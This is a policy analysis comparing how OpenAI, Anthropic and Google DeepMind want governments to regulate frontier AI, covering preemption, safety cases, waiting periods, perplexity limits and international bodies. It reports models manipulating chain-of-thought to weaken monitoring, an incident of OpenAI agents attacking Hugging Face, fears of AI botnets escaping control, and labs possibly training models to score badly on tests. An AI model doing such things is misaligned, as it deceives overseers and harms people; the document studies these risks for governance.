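The main danger is that Congress can preempt state laws the day a bill takes effect, while CAISI's tests and standards might take years to build. One of those laws, SB 53, is already in force and carries penalties. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework in place, and some federal duties, such as publishing safety frameworks, could begin almost at once because the states have already drafted them. But the evaluation would have to start later, because OpenAI wants it to wait until CAISI is ready. Congress could avoid most of the problem by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement starts working.

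Mowshowitz would seriously consider a deal like this, but has five worries. Fines of a million dollars wouldn't matter to companies of this size, and even a billion might not be enough. The federal government might enforce the law selectively or not at all. Congress might weaken state laws that were already compromises. Preemption might cover every frontier risk, including those the new law does nothing about, and Congress might never return to the subject. Politicians might believe they had solved the problem. He would accept preemption of specific duties that the federal law duplicates, such as audits and published frameworks.

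The worry about enforcement seems the hardest to fix through the wording of a federal law. While state laws are in place, California and New York can still prosecute if a federal administration loses interest, but preemption would leave the federal government as the only enforcer.

### From September: limits on development

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) went well beyond the blueprint in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that internal results had led him to strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. One of OpenAI's main safety tools is checking a model's chain of thought, the written steps it uses to reason through a problem, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's evaluations indicated that this tool was becoming less reliable, partly because models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it out. Pachocki concluded that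 no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Pachocki asked for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", meaning standards that a lab must meet before continuing. Until they exist, he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Such bars are stronger than anything in the June blueprint, because a lab can fail them and because they cover development as well as release. He suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. These enforcers differ greatly in power, and an auditor cannot halt a training run unless a law requires the lab to stop after a failed audit.

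Three days later, Lehane proposed policies based on the essay. He said governments should agree on when development should "slow or stop", and Congress should pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, in December according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Until then, he wanted states to keep legislating, a clear change from OpenAI's position in March 2025. For the content of the federal law, though, he referred to the June blueprint, which gives no one the power to stop development.

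OpenAI's international request became more technical. On 21 September, after talks between the United States and China and before an address by Altman to the United Nations, OpenAI released a proposal on global standards (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). *Building standards for the next phase of AI* mainly proposes a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. The United States would lead the work, and the standards would cover recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). Common measurements fall far short of an inspectorate, but two countries would need them to slow AI development together.

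A week later OpenAI made its most specific demand about training, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal reinforces what works. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. Whether such a rule would constrain a lab depends on who reads the documents and whether that person can reject them.

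### A unit for the limit

In October 2026 Pachocki suggested to rival labs a unit of the kind that OpenAI's yearly limit of 2023 had lacked, as Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reported. The unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, take a passage the model has never seen and note the probability, p, that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For n words:

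perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, the same as for a random choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity suits a shared limit in some ways. It tends to fall smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, and an inspector who can see a model's probabilities can calculate it quickly. Everyone would have to use the same secret text and correct for the different ways in which models split up words. A harder problem is that perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning and longer computation on each problem can both make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could make rapid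 progress while staying within the limit.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company uses isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse after release. A law that required only these measures would require nothing OpenAI doesn't already do. Then, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

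According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that post, labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and perplexity would be one of several tests for deciding when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI did not specify where the thresholds lie or what a lab must do to pass, and the 2023 post did not either.

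### Are the international and domestic proposals consistent?

OpenAI wants the world to be able to slow AI down, but the agency it designed for the United States can't hold back a single release. These positions can reasonably be seen as consistent, since a company can sincerely want a limit on every lab and still refuse to be the only one limited. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but that this doesn't make greatly accelerating the research the right collective choice. A US veto would restrict American labs but not Chinese ones, while an international limit could restrict both.

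The two proposals also concern different decisions. Blocking a release does little to slow training, so a company could consistently oppose a veto on releases and favour a slowdown in training. No country can agree to slow down at a certain point until somebody can measure how close that point is, and the blueprint gives CAISI that job. OpenAI wants the agency to be able to add responsibilities as risks become clearer, which could later include a veto.

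The case against is that an international body could not enforce an agreement on OpenAI by itself. If governments agreed next year to slow frontier training for six months, a US official would need the legal power to order OpenAI to stop a training run. The blueprint gives nobody that power. In 2023, Altman and his co-founders expected individual countries to implement the rules before an international agency took over, so a domestic law without this power would leave out a step their own plan depended on.

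Fear of abuse doesn't justify the distinction either. An international agency with a veto might favour some companies or act on vague grounds, just as a US one might, and American voters and courts would have less control over it.

The fishery argument is the best of the defences, but it supports a different domestic law from the one OpenAI proposed. Congress could give CAISI a power to halt training that takes effect only when China and other countries with frontier labs accept the same limit, but the June blueprint contains no such clause. With one, OpenAI would lose nothing to foreign competitors before those countries accepted, and the United States would enter any negotiation already able to carry out its part of an agreement.

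## What powers does Anthropic want governments to have?

Anthropic wants governments to be able to stop a frontier lab from releasing a dangerous model. Since November 2026, it has also wanted them to be able to stop a lab from training one. OpenAI's June blueprint would not give anyone either power. Anthropic asked for strict tests in 2023, mostly for disclosure in 2024 and 2025, and for binding rules again in 2026.

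### From tests to transparency, 2023 to 2025

Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023, two months after Altman. He warned that within two to three years AI might supply the steps that most people are missing to carry out a large biological attack. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and wanted new ones to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and government security experts. He also said the science of testing was at an early stage and asked Congress to fund it.

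By October 2024 Anthropic's request was milder. *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, but the law it described was mainly about disclosure. Companies would publish risk evaluations and a policy like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of internal rules that requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. Someone would check that the companies' statements were true. In 2025 Anthropic supported state transparency laws such as SB 53. These laws mostly required what Anthropic already did, since it had published its own policy in 2023.

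In the June 2026 essay, Amodei defended this approach by arguing that, given the uncertainty of those years, a detailed law might have missed the real risks. Anthropic had this problem with its own policy. When it committed to a fixed list of requirements, minor ones could take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. A law is much harder to amend than a company's own policy. Transparency was meant to produce evidence for better-targeted rules later.

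This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against what Amodei requested in 2023. Congress could have required models to pass tests and let an agency revise the tests as it learned more. Waiting for evidence also works only if the first clear evidence is survivable. In cybersecurity it was, because defenders had a chance to fix the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found, including some in every major operating system and browser. But with severe biological risks, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, as Amodei notes, so the first clear evidence could be an attack.

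### June 2026: power over releases

The legislative framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's June essay would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. About 2,900 H100 chips could perform that many operations in 100 days. The framework would also apply only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. This financial test would exempt universities and small start-ups, but also a new lab that spends $900 million and has no revenue.

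Developers above both thresholds would have to test their models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish the results along with regular risk reports, and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. They would have to secure the whole development environment against theft, including by foreign governments, and report safety incidents promptly.

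A government agency could do the outside testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers, an arrangement Amodei calls "regulatory markets". Private firms could probably hire experts faster than an agency. But if labs choose their own testers, a firm known to fail many models may struggle to find customers.

The government could "block or deter" deployment if the outside assessment led it to find an unacceptable risk. Blocking is a veto, but the government could deter deployment with fines alone. Anthropic wants the fines to depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations, which would partly answer Mowshowitz's worry that a million dollars means nothing to companies of this size. But Anthropic also says that policymakers could begin with lighter regulation. If the first law had fines but no veto, the lab would still decide whether to release the model.

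Amodei would limit the power to the four risks, so officials couldn't lawfully use it to punish a company for its chatbot's politics. Anthropic had its own reason to want clear criteria, because the Commerce Department ordered it that same month to cut off its foreign users.

He models the proposal on the FAA, but the comparison makes it sound a little stronger than it is. An aircraft can't fly without a certificate, so the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government would have to find an unacceptable risk before it could block a model, which puts more of the burden of proof on the state. The strength of this power would depend heavily on whether a lab could release a model before the assessment was finished.

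The FAA also shows what can go wrong with delegated testing. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei wants regulators to be able to reverse a model's release, much as the FAA can ground aircraft. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

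Amodei added that the most powerful systems may soon be less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that somebody could turn into a weapon. Governments might then need more aggressive rules, but he did not specify them because he didn't want to get ahead of the evidence. Rules for nuclear material cover possession as well as sale, so equivalent rules for AI would cover models that developers never release. Amodei proposed such rules five months later.

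### Jobs, medicine and public defences

Amodei wants governments to slow job losses first, and to support incomes if the losses are permanent. Besides the wage insurance and basic income he has suggested, he wants governments to collect much better data on job displacement, because they have access to figures that companies lack. He also proposes tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, grants for retraining, and universal capital accounts, which would give everyone a stake in investments. He accepts that these policies would make markets less efficient, because he expects AI to bring enough growth to pay for them. Anthropic promised substantial funding for this programme and its testing bill.

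In medicine, he wants regulators to do less, or at least to work faster. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through US or European approval, and he thinks a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm regulators. Agencies could, for example, decide now under what conditions they would accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, or simulated control groups in place of some patients.

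Under Anthropic's framework, governments would also prepare for safeguards to fail by watching for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Anthropic suggests ways to detect and shut down AI systems that act outside their developers' control, but concedes that these proposals are less developed than the rest.

### September 2026: a request to slow down

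In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei complained that some people in 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), Amodei considered slowing AI down fundamentally impossible at the time, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. He changed his position on 12 September.

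In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not treat this as OpenAI's problem alone, since similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

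He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He thought that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

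The first step of his plan was for every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators. They would report incidents, check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of the other labs. Such access would matter for any slowdown because outsiders who see only released products can't tell what a lab is training next.

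In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product, so the labs couldn't do all of this alone without legal risk, and Amodei wanted government support for the legally difficult parts. The third step would be to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

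Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them. In the longer *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection about penalties was right about step one on its own, because an evaluator invited by a company can report a problem but can't make the company fix it.

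### November 2026: five principles for a law

Part 2 of the essay partly answered Karpf. According to *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0", a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Part 2 has five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also listed what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
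|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Labs assess each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine each model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use | Makes the final decision itself |
| Embedded evaluators | All frontier labs admit outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee | Has begun working with them |
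| Speed limit | Labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | A qualified agency blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security | Has delayed its next large training run and paused general releases |

The biggest change since June is the power over training and internal use, which a veto over public releases would not cover. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, because the agency could act even without an imminent danger. He also notes that OpenAI's essay of the same day gave the government no role in enforcing the limits the essay proposed.

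Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process so that they don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that this would avoid disputes. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to keep contested judgements out of such decisions. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

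The same weakness affects the fifth principle. In September Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. A government could limit the computing power that labs spend on making models more capable, or it could block models that reach a certain capability without adequate safeguards. In November he preferred the second because it rewards a lab for making its models safer, according to Parekh, while a limit on computing power just slows everyone down. Lifland prefers the limit. An inspector can count chips. Finding out what research they are used for is harder, but probably still easier than proving that a new kind of mind is safe. Under the second approach, a lab that too easily persuades the agency that its safeguards are adequate doesn't have to slow down at all.

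Amodei also wants lawsuits and state laws to keep constraining labs. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that a company that obeys the new law should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. He also argued that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. In June, Anthropic had been willing to let a federal law preempt state laws on the matters it covered, provided it was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for state laws to be preempted across frontier safety, so the two companies now want quite different things from Congress.

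### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei says recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Labs have used AI for years to make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently, and nobody needs to ban that. He considers it dangerous when it is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. The waiting period is supposed to draw a line somewhere between the two.

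Suppose a lab finishes a much stronger model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, its researchers couldn't use that model to design or train a more capable successor until 30 April. They could keep using the previous model for that work, and safety researchers could study the new one. If the new model turned out to be deceptive, people would have a chance to notice before it helped build its successor. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

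The estimated delays to AI progress are modest. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with high uncertainty, and they assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

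The figures are low because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed six more generations of Claude before AI escapes human control, with no progress during the 14-day waits, and got 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation with 60-day waits gives 360 days, nearly three times the modelled figure. As Häggström intended, his assumption was generous to Amodei.

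The initial wait is too short to meet Amodei's own standard of an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the wait by 46 days, from 14 to 60, adds 89 days of delay, or a bit under two days for each extra day of waiting. If that ratio held, a full year of delay would require a wait of about six months. Amodei would let an agency increase the wait substantially, so the agency's discretion may matter more than the initial length. The fifth principle could add further delay, which these estimates don't include.

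The law would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". If it set the bar too high, a lab could make many small improvements and never have to wait. One possible measure is the text-prediction score that Pachocki proposed. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's results on this score over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called the score an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

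### What Anthropic does without a law

Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants in law. Häggström thinks this is indefensible, because a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei argues that a lab that falls behind loses much of its influence over the others, which are more likely to copy a leader's practices. This explains why he asks for a law, but it also means that Anthropic will hold itself to the full standard only when its competitors have to. Lifland thinks even the short wait has some value, partly because it lets a lab practise the technique.

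Anthropic put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he said no incident had caused the delay and that he could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

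The AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is consistent with what Amodei said. Six weeks can be half of a three-month lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic and everyone else continue their research. Better security for the weights would be useful even if the delay didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

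Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic loses by the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle questions like this if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

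Other measures look harder to fake. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior researchers, according to Parekh. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. The pause could cost Anthropic significant revenue if it lasts, but investors didn't seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news.

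Anthropic made all of these decisions itself and can reverse them. Amodei described them as experiments and hopes to formalise them over time. Until a law formalises them, only Anthropic can decide whether January's safety progress is good enough.

### Checks on governments and companies

Giving a government power over the labs creates another danger, which is partly why Amodei would not trust either states or companies alone with AI. A state needs many people to fight, spy and govern, and some of them will refuse an unlawful order, but a fully automated drone army might not. AI could also infer the private details of each person's life from all the data that brokers sell about a population, a use that surveillance law never anticipated.

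Amodei wants new limits on the state. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, would oversee autonomous weapons, for example through a judge or legal panel with an off switch. He would bar governments from using fully autonomous weapons against their own population, but accepts them for defence against foreign armies. He also wants Congress to stop agencies from buying bulk data from private companies for domestic surveillance.

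His most unusual proposal would give a person or company facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. Otherwise, a tax inspector with a far better AI could overwhelm a taxpayer, even one with the right to a lawyer. The proposal would be awkward to combine with Anthropic's other plans. If the government blocked a model's release as too dangerous but used the model in a prosecution, it would have to give the defendant supervised access or stop using it.

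Companies can also grow powerful enough to capture a state. Amodei gives the example of the East India Company, which ended up governing much of India. Besides regulation, he wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary firms do, and he cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust may be a useful check, but Anthropic designed it, so it can't replace one that the public controls.

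### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, people also began to debate whether humans should keep the power to decide at all. AI leaders were clashing over "surrendering human free will", according to an Axios headline of 25 November (linked in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Five days later, Altman and Brockman stated their view in the title of their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*.

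In September, Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used. He opposes full recursive self-improvement, which would leave people out of AI development altogether.

Keeping people in charge is hard because a government can give up power to AI one task at a time. It might let AI decide who gets a hospital bed, and later which building a drone attacks. If it delegated enough of these tasks, it would give up much of its power without ever deciding to. Amodei's limits on autonomous weapons deal with part of this problem. His five principles concern how labs build and release AI, so legislatures would have to decide separately which public decisions an approved model may make.

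## What does Google DeepMind want from international coordination?

Google DeepMind's best-known policy ideas come from Demis Hassabis, who ran the lab until August 2026. He would like researchers from around the world to work together on the last steps to AGI, under international oversight. In July 2026 he published a more modest but far more detailed plan for a US body to test frontier models. Google, which owns the lab, has mostly asked governments for other things.

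### A CERN, an IAEA and a UN

Hassabis developed his international proposal over several years. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he told The Guardian in October 2023 that the first step should be a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The next step would be an equivalent of CERN for AI safety research, followed perhaps one day by an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to audit AI systems.

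DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reported that by April 2025 Demis Hassabis was calling for a CERN-style hub for AGI research, paired with an oversight body like the IAEA. The oversight body would look for unsafe projects outside the hub. In interviews that year he also proposed a political body, something like the United Nations, through which many countries would help decide how to use AGI systems.

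In January 2026, Hassabis spoke of an international lab where the world's best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". Presumably that lab would take the final steps to AGI instead of Google and its rivals. This is a big change from a joint safety lab, which would study models that companies continue to build.

CERN is an odd model for an international AGI lab. Chatham House notes that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. If an AGI lab published everything it knew, anyone with enough chips could use the method. The lab would have to guard its model weights as closely as a weapons laboratory guards its secrets, while employing scientists from countries that distrust each other.

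### What Hassabis leaves open

Few details about these bodies are public, because Hassabis has usually described them in a few sentences of an interview. He hasn't specified which countries would belong, whether the inspectors could stop a project, or how the political body would settle a disagreement between countries such as the United States and China.

He also hasn't said who would pay. CERN costs its members roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than fifty times as much on capital projects in 2025, about $91 billion, largely on data centres and their equipment. So a joint lab at the frontier would need either public money on a scale that science has never received or the companies' own data centres.

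It is also unclear what would happen to Gemini. If Google kept its strongest models and lent the project some researchers, the joint lab would start out behind Google. If Google handed the models over, it would be giving up one of its most valuable products, and Alphabet's board would have to agree.

Hassabis is right that one body wouldn't be enough. A joint lab wouldn't slow a developer who stays outside it, so somebody has to find and stop such developers. If that works, the joint lab becomes the only place that builds the most powerful AI, and somebody has to control that monopoly. OpenAI's 2023 post offered a joint project and a yearly limit as alternatives, but Hassabis's three bodies would have to be set up at about the same time.

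Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has doubts about whether governments can coordinate on AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI, he said that rules only work when most nations agree to them. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), citing climate change as a discouraging example.

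### The pause question at Davos

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, and then described his CERN idea.

Hassabis's answer is a real concession from the head of a frontier lab, since he could have said that a pause would be a mistake even if everyone joined. But the question assumed the hard part, that everyone else would be willing to pause. No single company can bring that about, so his answer committed Google to nothing in the meantime. He would also need a way to know that the others had really paused, which the inspectors could provide. His answer is best read as support for governments arranging a pause, and we can't tell from it what he would do if, for example, four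 of the five leading labs agreed.

### Four possible institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gives a much fuller account of international bodies. It sets out four bodies that governments might create or build from existing organizations. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others included Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. DeepMind presented the paper in its own post, which *New DeepMind report on institutions for global AI governance* partly reproduces.

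The argument for acting internationally is that AI products and the harm they do cross borders, so a country can regulate its own labs well and still be harmed by labs elsewhere. Countries that fear falling behind may also regulate too little.

**A Commission on Frontier AI** would address disagreement among experts about the risks of AI, including whether it could cause human extinction. Like the IPCC, it would gather scientists to assess the evidence and would avoid telling governments what to do. The main obstacle was that there was little evidence to assess. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, and there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also nominate scientists who suit their interests. Ho and colleagues suspect that a smaller, less official panel might do better because it could move faster.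 Something close to this now exists. Bengio has since chaired an international report on AI safety, and the UN has set up a scientific panel.

**An Advanced AI Governance Organization** is the closest of the four to Hassabis's inspectorate. It would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly check compliance. The lightest check is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter one is to audit national regulators, as the UN's civil aviation agency does. The most intrusive is to find and inspect large data centres, which the paper warns will be harder for countries to agree on than self-reporting.

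Standards usually take years to write, and by then the models they were written for may be obsolete. Countries also need a reason to join the organization. One option is to give only members access to advanced AI or computing power. Another is for members to refuse imports of AI from countries that the organization hasn't certified, much as states can refuse flights from places that fail aviation standards. A small club of like-minded countries could start sooner, but might then find it harder to bring in the rest, which would be a problem if the rest included a country with a frontier lab.

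**A Frontier AI Collaborative** would address unequal access by buying or developing advanced AI and distributing it to countries that companies serve badly, as Gavi does with vaccines. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that it could make an AI race less dangerous, because a country that fell behind would still have access to strong models. But many poor countries lack the electricity, training and local businesses to make much use of a model. And a general-purpose system strong enough to protect one country's infrastructure is probably strong enough to attack another's, so distributing it widely would also make more countries capable of such attacks.

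**An AI Safety Project**, the part modelled on CERN, would give leading researchers the computing power, engineers and model access to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. Companies might refuse access, because visiting researchers could copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the model. The paper's partial solution is to give researchers only the access their work requires. They can design many tests using only a model's answers. Those who study its internal workings need the weights, but can often use an older model. The project might also take safety researchers away from the labs, where they can see how developers build the systems, though joint appointments would help.

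The paper doesn't recommend any of the four outright or claim that its grouping is the best one. Its version of CERN would do only safety research, like the one Hassabis wanted in 2023. The collaborative might build frontier AI, but mainly to share it. Neither institution would take over the last steps to AGI from Google.

### The July 2026 plan

In June 2026 Hassabis called for regulation that is "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with the technology, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). A month later he proposed a body that the United States could set up on its own. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them.

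The AI version would begin with voluntary testing. Labs would share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs if the situation became serious enough. Industry would provide most of the funding. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority and to be running by the end of the year.

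The compulsory stage would be stronger than OpenAI's June blueprint, which lets a developer release a model whatever the testers find. The compulsory stage would also cover foreign and open models, but not internal use. Only the slowdown could restrict internal use, and Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or whether a lab could refuse.

He would also define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks that the body updates regularly, unlike the laws and proposals that use a compute threshold. Better algorithms can make a compute threshold obsolete, which his definition avoids. However, a lab can influence a score much more easily than it can hide 29,000 chips, for example by training a model to do badly on the relevant tests. Hassabis expects labs to want the frontier label, and told Axios it would be a "prestige kind of asset to have". That seems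 plausible while testing is voluntary, but less so once a frontier model that fails can't be sold.

FINRA has a mixed record. In *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), a former FINRA enforcement chief complains that its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A consulting firm found that FINRA labeled no high-risk brokers as restricted in the first year after it gained the power to do so, though the firm counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Most American brokers must join FINRA to do business with the public, an advantage the AI body would initially lack. Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory.

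In an October 2026 interview with The Wall Street Journal, Hassabis gave a reason for going slowly. He said that laws written before anyone properly understands a technology will almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He also said he expected AGI in two to three years. If he is right on both points, the voluntary stage has to be very short, but he has set no deadline for ending it.

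### From a US body to an international one

Hassabis hopes the US body will be a starting point for shared international standards. Kahn describes one way this could happen without a treaty. Foreign companies that want American customers would have to pass the American tests, and other governments might then rely on the results, as many already rely on US drug approvals. But this wouldn't affect a government that builds a model for its own army and has no interest in selling it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* also questions why China would listen to an American standards body.

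The July plan is hard to connect to the three bodies Hassabis described in 2025. A tested set of methods would be useful to international inspectors, but he doesn't explain how a body funded by American companies and answerable to the US government would become one whose inspectors China would admit. The July essay also doesn't mention a joint lab. He may have concluded after Paris that a US body was the most he could get.

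### Hassabis, the lab and Google

It is also uncertain how far Hassabis speaks for anyone else. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that on 5 August 2026 he gave up running the lab to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now manages Google DeepMind, oversees Gemini's development, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. If governments asked for a slowdown, Kavukcuoglu would have to carry it out, and Pichai could overrule him.

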